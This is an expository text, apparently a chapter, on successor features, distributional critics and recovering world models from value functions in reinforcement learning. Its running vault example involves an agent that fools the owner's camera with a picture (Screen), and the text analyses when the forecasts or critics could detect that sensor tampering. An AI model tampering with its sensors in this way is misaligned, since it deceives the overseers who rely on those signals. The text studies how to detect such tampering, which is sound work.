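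In *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could choose useful prediction questions for itself in a tiny simulated world with a drought season and a monsoon season. The agent receives a reward of 1 for watering its field in a drought or leaving it alone in a monsoon, but it cannot observe the season. With only its observations, it did no better than chance. Its choices became nearly optimal when it was given two expert-designed forecasts, one of how long it would be until watering produced growth and one of how long until it did not. An agent that adjusted the cumulants and policies of its own two forecasts did about as well. The method was sensitive to its step sizes, and the researchers left larger worlds to future work.

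The forecasts in this experiment contained information about a hidden fact, the season, because the season affects what watering will do. The agent found these forecasts by reducing its errors in predicting reward. In the small vault, the weight on the pedestal does not affect the reward under Screen, so an agent that chose its questions this way would have no reason to forecast the weight. The owner would have to install the scale and ask for the forecast.

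## Successor features

Each Horde demon is trained to predict the answer to one question, so a new question requires training a new demon. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation, which predicts how often the agent will visit each state. People can later assign a reward to every state and compute the expected total, so they can use the same predictions to answer many questions.

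### Counting future visits

For a fixed policy, M(s, s′) is the expected number of steps the agent will spend in state s′ if it starts in s, with later steps discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[1{S₀ = s′} + γ1{S₁ = s′} + γ²1{S₂ = s′} + … | S₀ = s]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Each column of M is therefore a general value function whose cumulant is 1 on each visit to one particular state and 0 elsewhere.

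Let P be the transition matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the policy. The probabilities for n steps are the entries of Pⁿ, so

M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by γP gives the same series without its first term, so γPM = M − I. Rearranging gives

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

Suppose the agent can see whether a diamond is in its vault. At each step the diamond stays with probability 0.9, and once stolen it never comes back. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted time with the diamond present is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The discounted steps add up to 10 in total, so the expected discounted time after the theft is about 4.74.

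| Starting state | Probability that the diamond is there next step | Probability that it is gone next step | Discounted steps with the diamond | Discounted steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Diamond gone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) shows that M turns any reward into its value function. If R lists the average reward for a step that begins in each state, then V = MR. A reward of 1 per step with the diamond gives a value of 5.26 at the start. If the owner changes the reward to 2 with the diamond and −1 without it, the agent can compute the new value without further experience, as 2 × 5.26 − 4.74, or about 5.79.

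The agent can learn M without receiving any reward. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, give the temporal-difference update for a step from s to s′:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[1{s = j} + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

Suppose the agent's estimates for "diamond present" are 5 steps with the diamond and 5 without, and then a theft occurs. The improved estimates are 1 and 0.9 × 10 = 9, so with α = 0.1 the row moves from (5, 5) to (4.6, 5.4). Stachenfeld and colleagues propose that place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, encode counts of this kind. Their model reproduces how the cells' firing patterns distort around barriers.

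### Recovering the transitions

Anyone who has the whole matrix M can work backwards to P:

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

In the example, the first row of M⁻¹ is (0.19, −0.09). Subtracting it from (1, 0) gives (0.81, 0.09), and dividing by 0.9 gives (0.9, 0.1), the original transition probabilities. A complete set of visit counts therefore determines all the transition probabilities between states under this policy.

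P combines the environment's behaviour with the policy's choices, so M does not show what would happen if the agent acted differently. A version of M that counts visits to state-action pairs would show the effect of each action, provided its entries were accurate even for actions the policy rarely takes.

M is also defined over the agent's own states. If the agent sees only the camera picture, its two states are "camera shows a diamond" and "camera shows an empty vault". Under Screen, the first row of M would then be (10, 0), and inverting M would correctly show that the picture never changes, but M would not contain the diamond's location.

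### From states to features

A full table is practical only for small problems. Twenty on/off sensors can produce about a million different states, and M would have about a trillion entries. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the states with a shorter list of features, φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ · w. The successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature:

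ψπ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Because the weights w are the same at every step, they can be taken outside the sum:

Qπ(s, a) = ψπ(s, a) · w

The learned part, ψ, describes what will happen under the policy, and w describes what someone cares about. The small vault's camera and scale forecasts are successor features, with values (9, 9) for Guard and (10, 0) for Screen.

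| Reward weights (camera, scale) | Value of Guard | Value of Screen |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 9 | 5 |

An agent trained only on the camera reward can supply the other two rows if it also learned the forecast for the scale. After training, the owner can get a prediction for a new combination of the signals with one multiplication.

These answers evaluate policies the agent already has, but the best policy for the new reward may be one it has never learned. Barreto and colleagues address this by storing successor features for several policies. In each state, the agent computes every action's value under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If all the computed values are within ε of the true values, the resulting policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound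 is 2.

In one experiment, an agent collected three kinds of objects in a simulated four-room building, and their rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others.

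### Where the features come from

Designers can choose the features by hand. For the robot arm, Barreto and colleagues used the distances to the 12 targets. An agent can also learn features by learning to predict the rewards of several tasks. In the four-room building, agents that learned features from the first 20 tasks performed well sooner than an agent whose features predicted the reward exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features gave a more frequent training signal.

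Without example tasks, choosing the features requires some other criterion. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compared ten ways of getting them on 13 tasks involving simulated mazes and walking bodies. The agents learned from recorded behaviour without rewards, then had to perform each task without further training. Only one kind of feature, Laplacian eigenfunctions, worked consistently. These features change as little as possible from one step to the next while staying distinct from each other. Agents using them reached 74% of the performance of a standard method trained on each task's rewards.

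A permanent theft might well produce such a feature, since it makes a lasting change to the state. But the agent's state would have to show the theft, and the recorded behaviour would have to include enough thefts.

Features that let an agent act well may still give wrong forecasts. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of positions around which the agent can move in either direction. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's position, are enough to find the best policy for reaching any position. Suppose the ring has 12 positions and the reward is 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. The closest weighted sum of the two features is a smooth wave that peaks at 1/6. The agent can still reach the goal by following this wave, but if it could stay there forever, the forecast of its future reward would be 1.67 when the correct value is 10.

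Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derives the features that give the best average performance on randomly chosen tasks. The same features are best for reaching random goals, for rewards spread over all states, and for a few scattered rewards. The derivation assumes that policies stay close to a reference policy, and it does not provide an algorithm for learning the features. The best features are the ones that, treated as rewards, give the largest advantages for their size. A quantity that no action affects has an advantage of zero everywhere, so this criterion would never select it. Features chosen for good performance could therefore omit a danger that the agent can't influence but its owner could.

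### Two sensors that disagree

Even accurate successor features for sensible signals can omit evidence of tampering. Consider two new plans for the vault, A and B. Under plan A, the camera and the scale are equally likely to both register the diamond forever or both register its absence forever. Under plan B, exactly one of them registers the diamond forever, and it is equally likely to be either one. Plan B might be a thief's scheme to fool either the camera with a picture or the scale with an equal weight.

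Each sensor is on half the time under either plan, so each feature has an expected total of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

| Discounted total | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Camera registers the diamond | 5 | 5 |
| Scale registers the diamond | 5 | 5 |
| Both register it | 5 | 0 |
| The sensors disagree | 0 | 10 |

The successor features are (5, 5) for both plans. Any reward that is a weighted sum of the two signals therefore gives both plans the same value. But the sensors always disagree under plan B, and an owner worried about tampering would want to know that.

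No choice of weights can recover the last row. If c and d are the camera and scale signals, each 0 or 1, their disagreement is c + d − 2cd. The product cd depends on both signals at the same moment, so its average cannot be calculated from separate forecasts of the averages of c and d. The original table of visits would have kept this information, because "camera on, scale off" would have been a separate state.

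Adding disagreement as a third feature solves the problem for these two sensors. The robot in the nexting experiment had 53 sensors, so a disagreement feature for every pair would require 1,378 more forecasts, fewer than the 2,160 that a laptop updated there. But someone would have to define disagreement between, say, a heat sensor and a microphone. Covering every combination of 53 on/off signals would take about nine quadrillion features.

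Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, propose a more general remedy. Their agent learns ξ, the discounted probability of each complete list of feature values, and the value of an action is then

Qπ(s, a) = Σ R(φ) ξπ(s, a, φ)

where the sum runs over all possible lists φ and R can be any function of them. Under plan A, ξ is 5 for "both on" and 5 for "both off". Under plan B it is 5 for each of the two mismatches, so a reward for disagreement gets the correct values, 0 and 10. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that their learning rule converges, and report better results than with ordinary successor features even when rewards are weighted sums.

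ξ is still an average over possible futures. It would be the same if the sensors under plan A switched on and off together at random at every step, although a single run would then look very different. The distributional successor measure, from *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024), distinguishes such cases by forecasting the probability of each whole pattern of visits.

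### Successor measures and forward-backward representations

When states vary continuously, as a robot's position does, the agent will almost never return to exactly the same state. The successor measure therefore counts expected visits to a region of states instead. To learn these counts with neural networks, Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced forward-backward representations:

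M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here F and B are lists of d numbers. F describes where the agent is likely to go, B describes a possible destination, and ρ is how common that destination is in the training data. The vector z specifies a policy, and one pair of networks covers a family of policies.

To use a new reward r, one multiplies B(s) by r(s) for many recorded states and averages the results to get z_r. The policy for z_r should earn a high reward, and F(s, a, z) · z_r forecasts how much of the new reward any other policy z in the family would earn. An owner could thus estimate the diamond weight to expect from a policy that the agent learned for the camera reward.

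Forward-backward representations don't require anyone to choose features beforehand, because training finds the features that best describe where the agent goes. In Touati and colleagues' comparison, they reached 81% of the standard method's performance, and 85% on the best set of recorded behaviour. All the environments were deterministic and fairly small.

The number of dimensions, d, limits what these representations can express. In the two-state vault, the true rows of M are (5.26, 4.74) and (0, 10). With d = 1, F and B can only produce a matrix whose rows are multiples of each other, and the closest such matrix has rows of about (1.41, 5.69) and (2.33, 9.43). This matrix predicts more time with the diamond after a theft than before one. It also has no inverse, so nobody could recover the transition probabilities from it.

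Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer dimensions, the forecast of the best policy's value can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Blier and colleagues found that the approximation keeps long-range relationships between states and ignores small-scale ones. So it would be more likely to keep a lasting change in the vault than a brief one.

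Designers can reduce the difficulty by restricting what B receives. Touati and Ollivier gave F camera images but gave B only the agent's position, which is enough for any reward that depends only on position. In the two-sensor vault, B could receive only the camera and scale signals. These signals have four possible combinations, so four dimensions would be enough to forecast any function of them, including whether they disagree.

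### Behaviour foundation models

Models trained this way are now often called behaviour foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as a model that, with little or no extra computation, gives near-optimal policies for any reward in an environment. *BFM-Zero* (2025) is a behaviour foundation model for controlling humanoids.

Training F and B can be unstable because F depends on the policies, and the policies use F to choose actions. In a test with three states and three actions, Zheng and colleagues found that the ordinary method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that produced the data, then uses F to choose better actions for a new reward. Its errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps in the same test.

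Zheng and colleagues also compared seven methods on ten sets of simulated control tasks. The table shows results for five of the sets, and scores are comparable only within a row. TD-JEPA is a method from 2025.

| Tasks | Ordinary FB | One-step FB | TD-JEPA | Best of the methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 316 | 619 |
| Running cheetah | 271 | 378 | 185 | 378 |
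| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 461 | 645 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 | 14 |

Over all ten sets, one-step FB scored about 1.4 times as high as ordinary FB on average, and it was best or close to best on five. Its stability has a drawback for forecasting, because its F and B describe the policy that collected the data and so do not directly forecast what the improved policy will do.

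These scores also measure how well the agents act rather than whether their forecasts are correct. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the quality of a forward-backward model depends on its number of dimensions and on how much of the environment its data cover.

The person asking also has to express the question as a reward. In most of Touati and colleagues' tests, this took 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. To ask about the diamond, its owner would have to label recorded states by whether the diamond was there. If the owner judged by the camera, the labels would record whether the diamond appeared in the picture, so even a perfect model would forecast 10 for Screen.

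## Distributional critics

Each run of Guard in the small vault returns 10 if the plan works and 0 if it fails. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, which is 9. A distributional critic predicts how likely each possible return is.

### The return as a random variable

Let Z(s, a) be the return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Z is a random variable, which means that its value depends on chance, and its mean is Q(s, a). Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, base their learning method on a Bellman equation for Z itself:

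Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′)

The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The right-hand side is random because it depends on the reward R, the next state S′ and action A′, and everything that happens after that. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

If the policy stays fixed, any initial guess about the distributions converges to the true ones when the right-hand side is applied repeatedly. Bellemare and colleagues prove this using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Turning Guard's distribution into Screen's means moving a probability of 0.1 from 0 to 10, so the distance between them is 1. Each application reduces the largest error in any state to at most γ times its previous value.

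This guarantee does not extend to an agent that keeps switching to whichever action has the highest mean. Suppose a third plan leads to the brief camera fault described earlier and always gives a return of 9. An agent that alternates between this plan and Guard would keep changing its forecast between "certainly 9" and "10 or 0", even though the mean stays at 9.

### Categorical and quantile critics

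A network cannot output a probability for every real number, so it has to approximate the distribution of returns. Bellemare and colleagues' categorical algorithm, C51, uses 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and outputs a probability for each.

A smaller critic whose fixed returns are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 can illustrate the update. The agent has just received a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. For the next state, the critic assigns a probability of 0.8 to a return of 10 and 0.2 to a return of 4.

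| Step | Outcome with probability 0.8 | Outcome with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the returns forecast for the next state | 10 | 4 |
| Multiply by 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Add the reward of 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Share the probability between the nearest fixed returns | 10 | 40% to 4, 60% to 5 |

The new target is 10 with probability 0.8, 5 with probability 0.12 and 4 with probability 0.08. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these, much as it would for a classifier. The target's mean is 8.92, which is the target ordinary temporal-difference learning would use. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) later proved that a sample-based version of this method converges.

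The last step adds some spread, because it splits a certain return of 4.6 between 4 and 5. Bellemare and colleagues found that C51's forecasts for Atari games were often close to bell curves, although the games are deterministic, and they suspected that the fixed grid of returns was the cause. A wide forecast from a categorical critic therefore doesn't always reflect chance in the world.

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) instead fix the probabilities and have the critic learn the returns. A critic with ten outputs gives each a probability of 0.1, so it can represent Guard exactly with one output at 0 and nine at 10.

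Each output estimates the τ-quantile of the return, the value that a share τ of runs fall below. Training moves the output up in proportion to τ when a sampled return is above it, and down in proportion to 1 − τ when the return is below it. The lowest of ten outputs has τ = 0.05. Under Guard, the average upward pull on it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the average downward pull is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so it settles at 0. The next output has τ = 0.15, with average pulls of 0.135 up and 0.085 down, so it settles at 10.

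With only four outputs, the lowest has τ = 0.125. The upward pull is stronger there too, so all four settle at 10, and the critic gives the same outputs for Guard as for Screen. A critic with N outputs can miss any bad outcome whose probability is below 1/(2N), so warning of rare failures requires many outputs.

Both kinds of critic improved agents' play. Across 57 Atari games, C51's median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DQN, the same kind of agent with an ordinary value network. Dabney and colleagues' best quantile agent reached 211%. These agents still chose the action with the highest mean, so the improvement came from learning better values, not from avoiding risk.

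### What the shape of the forecast adds

The distribution distinguishes cases that the mean does not. Guard's forecast is split between 10 and 0, while the forecast for the plan with the brief camera fault is a single point at 9. This difference matters when planning around risk. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a world model that gives correct values may still be inadequate for such planning.

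A distribution can also show that a particular action is dangerous. At one moment in Space Invaders, three actions would have made C51's agent fire too early and eventually lose the game. C51 gave each a significant probability of zero return.

The shape of the predicted distribution sometimes points to a hidden fact. In Pong, the timing of a reward depends on values in the machine's memory that the screen does not show. C51's forecast had two peaks over five consecutive frames because the agent could not determine whether the reward was still to come. An observer could infer from the peaks that something unseen affects the reward, but would need other evidence to identify it.

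In the small vault, the extra information favours the wrong plan. Guard has a one-in-ten chance of returning 0, while Screen never returns 0. An agent that compares plans by their average return over the worst tenth of runs would score Guard at 0 and Screen at 10, so caution about reward would make it prefer Screen more strongly.

Screen cannot always be recognised by its suspiciously certain return. Suppose the picture falls down immediately with probability 0.1, and the camera then shows an empty vault throughout. Screen now returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, exactly like Guard.

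| Quantity | Guard | Screen, with a picture that may fall |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a return of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a return of 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 9 | 9 |
| Variance | 9 | 9 |
| Average over the worst tenth of runs | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that the owner keeps the diamond | 0.9 | 0 |

Adding more rows of statistics would not help, because any function of a distribution gives the same result for two identical distributions. If the diamond is usually safe under one plan and always stolen under the other, the owner cannot use any such function to tell which plan is which. For example, an alarm that sounds when the probability of a zero return exceeds 5% would sound for both plans. This argument covers only the critic's output, and the activations of the network that computes it may still differ between the plans.

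### Chance and ignorance

Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution describes randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment, so a narrow forecast need not be a confident one. After a million runs of Guard, a good critic should still assign a probability of 0.1 to a return of 0, although more training on Guard would barely improve its predictions. A critic that has never been trained on Screen might put all its probability on a single return because of how the network generalises.

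During training, the variance of a learned distribution mixes uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to lack of data. *ADDQ* (2025) treats the variance as an estimate of the part due to chance, distorted by lack of data, and the distortion shrinks as data accumulate. According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), the variance converges to the part due to chance once there is enough data, so it cannot measure uncertainty due to lack of data.

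A common remedy is to train several distributional critics and compare them. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) defines one measure for each kind of uncertainty, using B critics with forecasts P₁ to P_B:

Chance = (1/B) Σ Var(P_b)

Ignorance = (1/B) Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

P* is a consensus forecast made by averaging the critics' quantiles. W₂, a version of the Wasserstein distance, is the square root of the average squared distance moved. Two groups of ten critics illustrate the difference.

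| | All ten critics forecast 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise | Nine critics forecast a certain 10, and one a certain 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | 10 with probability 0.9, 0 otherwise | 10 with probability 0.9, 0 otherwise |
| Chance | 9 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 9 |

Disagreement of the second kind would be a useful sign that the agent is considering a plan it has rarely tried, but it would disappear with practice. Ten critics trained on many runs of Screen would all learn its returns correctly and agree, because they had been ignorant only of the recorded reward. The critics could also agree from the start if they all generalise in the same mistaken way.

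### Joint distributions over several signals

A critic can forecast the totals of several cumulants together. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) studies how to learn their joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of totals. With the vault's camera and scale as cumulants, Guard produces totals of (10, 10) with probability 0.9, and Screen with the unreliable picture produces (10, 0) with probability 0.9. Both produce (0, 0) otherwise.

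Averages would already separate those two plans, at (9, 9) and (9, 0). They could not separate the earlier plans A and B, in which the two sensors always agree or always disagree, because the averages are (5, 5) for both. A separate distribution for each sensor would not help either, since each total is 0 or 10 with equal probability under both plans. The joint distribution does separate them:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
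|---|---|---|
| Possible totals (camera, scale), equally likely | (10, 10) or (0, 0) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Average of camera minus scale | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution of camera minus scale | Always 0 | 10 or −10 |

As the last row illustrates, the joint distribution is enough to calculate the full return distribution for any reward that is a weighted sum of the cumulants, without further training.

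The forecast still covers only the cumulants that someone chose. A thief who rigged the camera and the scale to fail together one time in ten would reproduce Guard's joint distribution exactly. Totals also omit timing. Without discounting, totals of (1, 1) could mean that both sensors were on at the same step or at different steps.

The computation required limits the number of signals. A grid with 51 values per cumulant has 2,601 points for two cumulants and 132,651 for three. Wiltzer and colleagues tested a categorical method on small random environments, comparing it with a list method that represents the distribution by a list of equally likely totals. With two cumulants, the categorical method's accuracy improved sharply as they added points, while the list method did well with few points but gained little from more. With three cumulants, the categorical method needed far more points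 to outperform the list method. The list method should scale better to many cumulants, though nobody had proved that its learning rule converges. The categorical method has a convergence proof, but only for a version whose learned "probabilities" may be negative as long as they add up to 1.

With one cumulant for every state, the joint distribution is the distributional successor measure, which is a distribution over patterns of future visits. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* illustrates it with a T-shaped maze. At the fork, the agent goes right with probability 1/2, left with probability 1/3 and back with probability 1/6. Ordinary visit counts average these three journeys together, while the distributional measure represents each one separately, along with its probability.

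People can then choose a reward after training and still get its whole return distribution, provided the reward depends only on the state. One test on a windy grid used the learned measure to compare two policies under a reward absent from training. The results correctly showed that one policy was better on average and the other was better over the worst 40% of runs. Successor features could have given only the comparison of averages. But the measure still relies on the agent's own states, so it can show whether the diamond is in the vault only if those states do.

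### Distributional critics in current systems

Several methods for training language models use distributional critics. *Q♯* (2025) learns the distribution of future reward under a reference model, and *DFPO* (2026) computes advantages separately for each quantile. *DVPO* (2025) averages the quantiles from several heads on one network. This makes the forecast more stable but discards the disagreement between heads, which could indicate ignorance.

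If the only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end of the answer, the probability of a 1 determines the whole distribution. An exact distributional critic then contains no more information than an exact ordinary one, so any benefit has to come from easier training. Either kind can predict failure before the answer is finished. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a well-trained critic estimates the probability of success from unfinished answers, and that a frozen critic can replace the reward labels in later training without loss of performance. However, the critic's scores also depended on the length of the answer, and the policy could exploit this bias until the researchers corrected the scores and reduced them to two levels.

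The company Physical Intelligence uses a categorical critic to train a robot policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the critic as a separate network built on a 670-million-parameter model, which is smaller than the policy's. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and assigns a probability to each of 201 ranges of return. Each step has a reward of −1 and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty, so the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took. People decide which attempts succeeded. The critic learns directly from these results, without the distributional Bellman equation.

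During training on a task, the method calculates each action's advantage from the critic's mean forecasts 50 steps apart and the rewards in between. The policy learns from all the data, with a label showing whether each action's advantage was high, and can then be given the "high" label to prompt it for high-advantage actions. Practice on the robots more than doubled hourly successes at making espresso and folding varied laundry items, and roughly halved the failure rate. The practice data also included human corrections, so these gains are not due to the critic alone. In a stricter test without corrections, the policy learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts, after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

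This method uses only the mean, so it discards any information about failure in the rest of the distribution. A middling value might mean that the robot will certainly finish, but slowly, or that it will either finish soon or fail completely. In the second case, the 201 probabilities would have a separate peak at the low end, and an operator could read the total probability in that peak as the chance of failure. Amin and colleagues do not report testing this.

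Amin and colleagues show recorded attempts in which the mean value drops when the robot makes a mistake. These examples suggest that the critic can detect mistakes, but they don't report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or how early the drop comes. The critic may be less accurate on attempts that a person rescued, because its training data can include such attempts and the HIL-SERL critics discussed earlier overestimated the return in them.

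Failure detection does not require a critic. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks how far the policy's last-layer activations are from those on its training data, and whether the overlapping action sequences it plans are consistent. The method needs no examples of failure and no second network. But it responds to unfamiliar situations and inconsistent plans, so a robot that had often practised hanging the picture in front of the camera could do it again undetected.

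## How much of the world can be recovered from value functions

A single value leaves out most of what will happen, but a critic gives a value for every state, and the Bellman equation relates each value to the values of the states that can follow. Someone who has all the values and rewards might therefore be able to work out the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A complete list of these transition probabilities is a world model. Ordinary values determine one only under certain conditions, but the successor representation always does, because it counts visits to each state separately.

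### When different worlds have the same values

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates value equivalence with a maze in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Under the best policy, arriving in a cell d steps from the goal is worth γᵈ. With γ at 0.9, two cells X and Y that are each three steps from the goal are both worth 0.9³ = 0.729. If turning left at a junction leads to X and turning right leads to Y, the critic gives both turns a value of 0.729. It would give them the same values in a maze where left led to Y and right led to X.

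A second goal can separate the two cells:

| | Steps to goal A | Value for goal A | Steps to goal B | Value for goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell X | 3 | 0.729 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Cell Y | 3 | 0.729 | 4 | 0.656 |

If the agent has learned values for both goals, a left turn worth 0.729 for goal A and 0.81 for goal B must lead to X.

One goal is enough if no two states share a value and every action has a single fixed outcome. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation for this case:

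V(s′) = (V(s) − r) / γ

If a state is worth 6.4, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the next state must be worth 6, so one can identify it by looking for the state with that value. The method works best where values change steeply from one state to the next, because a small error in the critic can lead to the wrong state where values are nearly flat. Adamczyk derives error bounds that depend on this steepness.

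An earlier paper, *World Value Functions* (2022), inferred the transitions in a grid of rooms from an agent's values for many goals. Some inferred moves were wrong because the agent's values were not close to optimal for every state and goal. Restricting the possible next states and goals to neighbouring cells corrected these errors.

### Why values may not reveal what the agent expects

When an agent prefers one action to another, people may want to know what it expects each action to lead to. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that in general nobody can recover these expectations from the agent's values after training.

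The proof uses a small decision tree, which we can picture as a corridor with a room on each side. Each room has two exits, which give rewards of 2 and 1 in the left room and 1 and 2 in the right room. There are no other rewards. Without discounting, the corridor and both rooms all have a value of 2. An agent that will go left can have exactly the same values as one that will go right, so no procedure that uses only the values can predict the future correctly for both. The same problem can arise whenever several policies are equally good.

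Yau and colleagues address this by learning a belief map alongside the values. The map H(s, a) is a version of the successor representation that counts expected visits to state-action pairs. After each step, training updates the map in the same way as the value, but with a count of the current pair in place of the reward. If both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying each pair's expected visits by its reward and summing gives exactly Q(s, a) at every stage of training. The map therefore shows which future the value was based on, even if the value is wrong.

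Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded hands, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map helped explain why by showing that the agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it drew another card. Simulating the agent's play would have shown what usually happens after a draw, but not the mistaken expectation behind the agent's choice. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two distinct routes that the values alone did not reveal.

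The guarantee applies to tables of values. Neural networks start from random weights, so their maps and values agree only approximately. Like the full successor representation, the map is best suited to small problems. The map doesn't help with an agent already trained without one.

### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues propose P-learning, a method for recovering a world model from an agent that has already been trained. Q-learning, a standard way of learning action values, adjusts the values until they satisfy the Bellman equation in a fixed world. P-learning instead keeps the values fixed and adjusts a world model until the equation holds. It requires the agent's action values, its policy and the reward function for each of its goals. In general value function terms, each goal supplies a different cumulant.

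Let M(s′, g) be what arriving in state s′ is worth for goal g:

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

The value of an action is the average of these numbers over the states it might lead to:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

For each state and action, this becomes MP = Q, where M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state. The agent's values, policy and rewards determine M and Q, so the only unknown is P, the list of transition probabilities.

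Suppose the floor at the maze junction is slippery, so a left turn leads to X with probability p and to Y with probability q. The critic values the left turn at 0.729 for goal A and 0.772 for goal B. The equations are

0.729p + 0.729q = 0.729

0.81p + 0.656q = 0.772

The first equation only requires the probabilities to add up to 1. Solving the two equations together gives p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, after rounding. The result is sensitive to errors in the critic. If the critic's output for goal B were 0.01 too high, the recovered value of p would rise by about 0.065.

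For larger problems, P-learning starts from a guess P₀ and repeatedly reduces the mismatch:

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

Letcher and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size α, this converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which generalises the inverse and exists for every matrix. The first term is the part of the world model that the values determine, and the second is what remains of the initial guess. If the goals distinguish the states completely, M⁺M equals the identity matrix I and the guess has no effect. Otherwise, the method returns whichever of the best-fitting models is closest to the guess. With goal A alone, an initial guess of 50% for each cell would stay the same, and so would a guess of 90% and 10%, because both fit the critic's value perfectly.

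### How many goals are enough

The number of goals needed depends on how unpredictable the world is. For worlds with finitely many states, Letcher and colleagues prove that the following numbers are enough for almost all reward functions.

| What an action can lead to | Number of goals |
|---|---|
| One fixed state | 1 |
| Up to N states, and one knows which they are | N − 1 |
| Up to N states, but one doesn't know which they are | 2N − 1 |
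| Any state | The number of states |

"Almost all" means that someone who drew the rewards at random from a continuous range would have no chance of drawing an exception.

More policies or discount factors can't always replace more goals. Letcher and colleagues describe worlds that can't be identified from the values of a single reward, even with values for every policy and discount factor. For example, suppose three rooms without exits give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. One door always leads to the room with reward 1, and another is equally likely to lead to the room with reward 0 or the room with reward 2. Both doors have the same value for every γ, and no policy can change what happens inside the rooms. P-learning uses only averages, so it couldn't distinguish the doors from this reward alone. A distributional critic could, since with γ at 0.9 the return is always 10 through the first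 door and either 0 or 20 through the second.

### Exact ties and complete tables

P-learning and the impossibility result from Yau and colleagues make different assumptions about the rewards and about what information is available. This is why P-learning can recover from values what their result appears to rule out.

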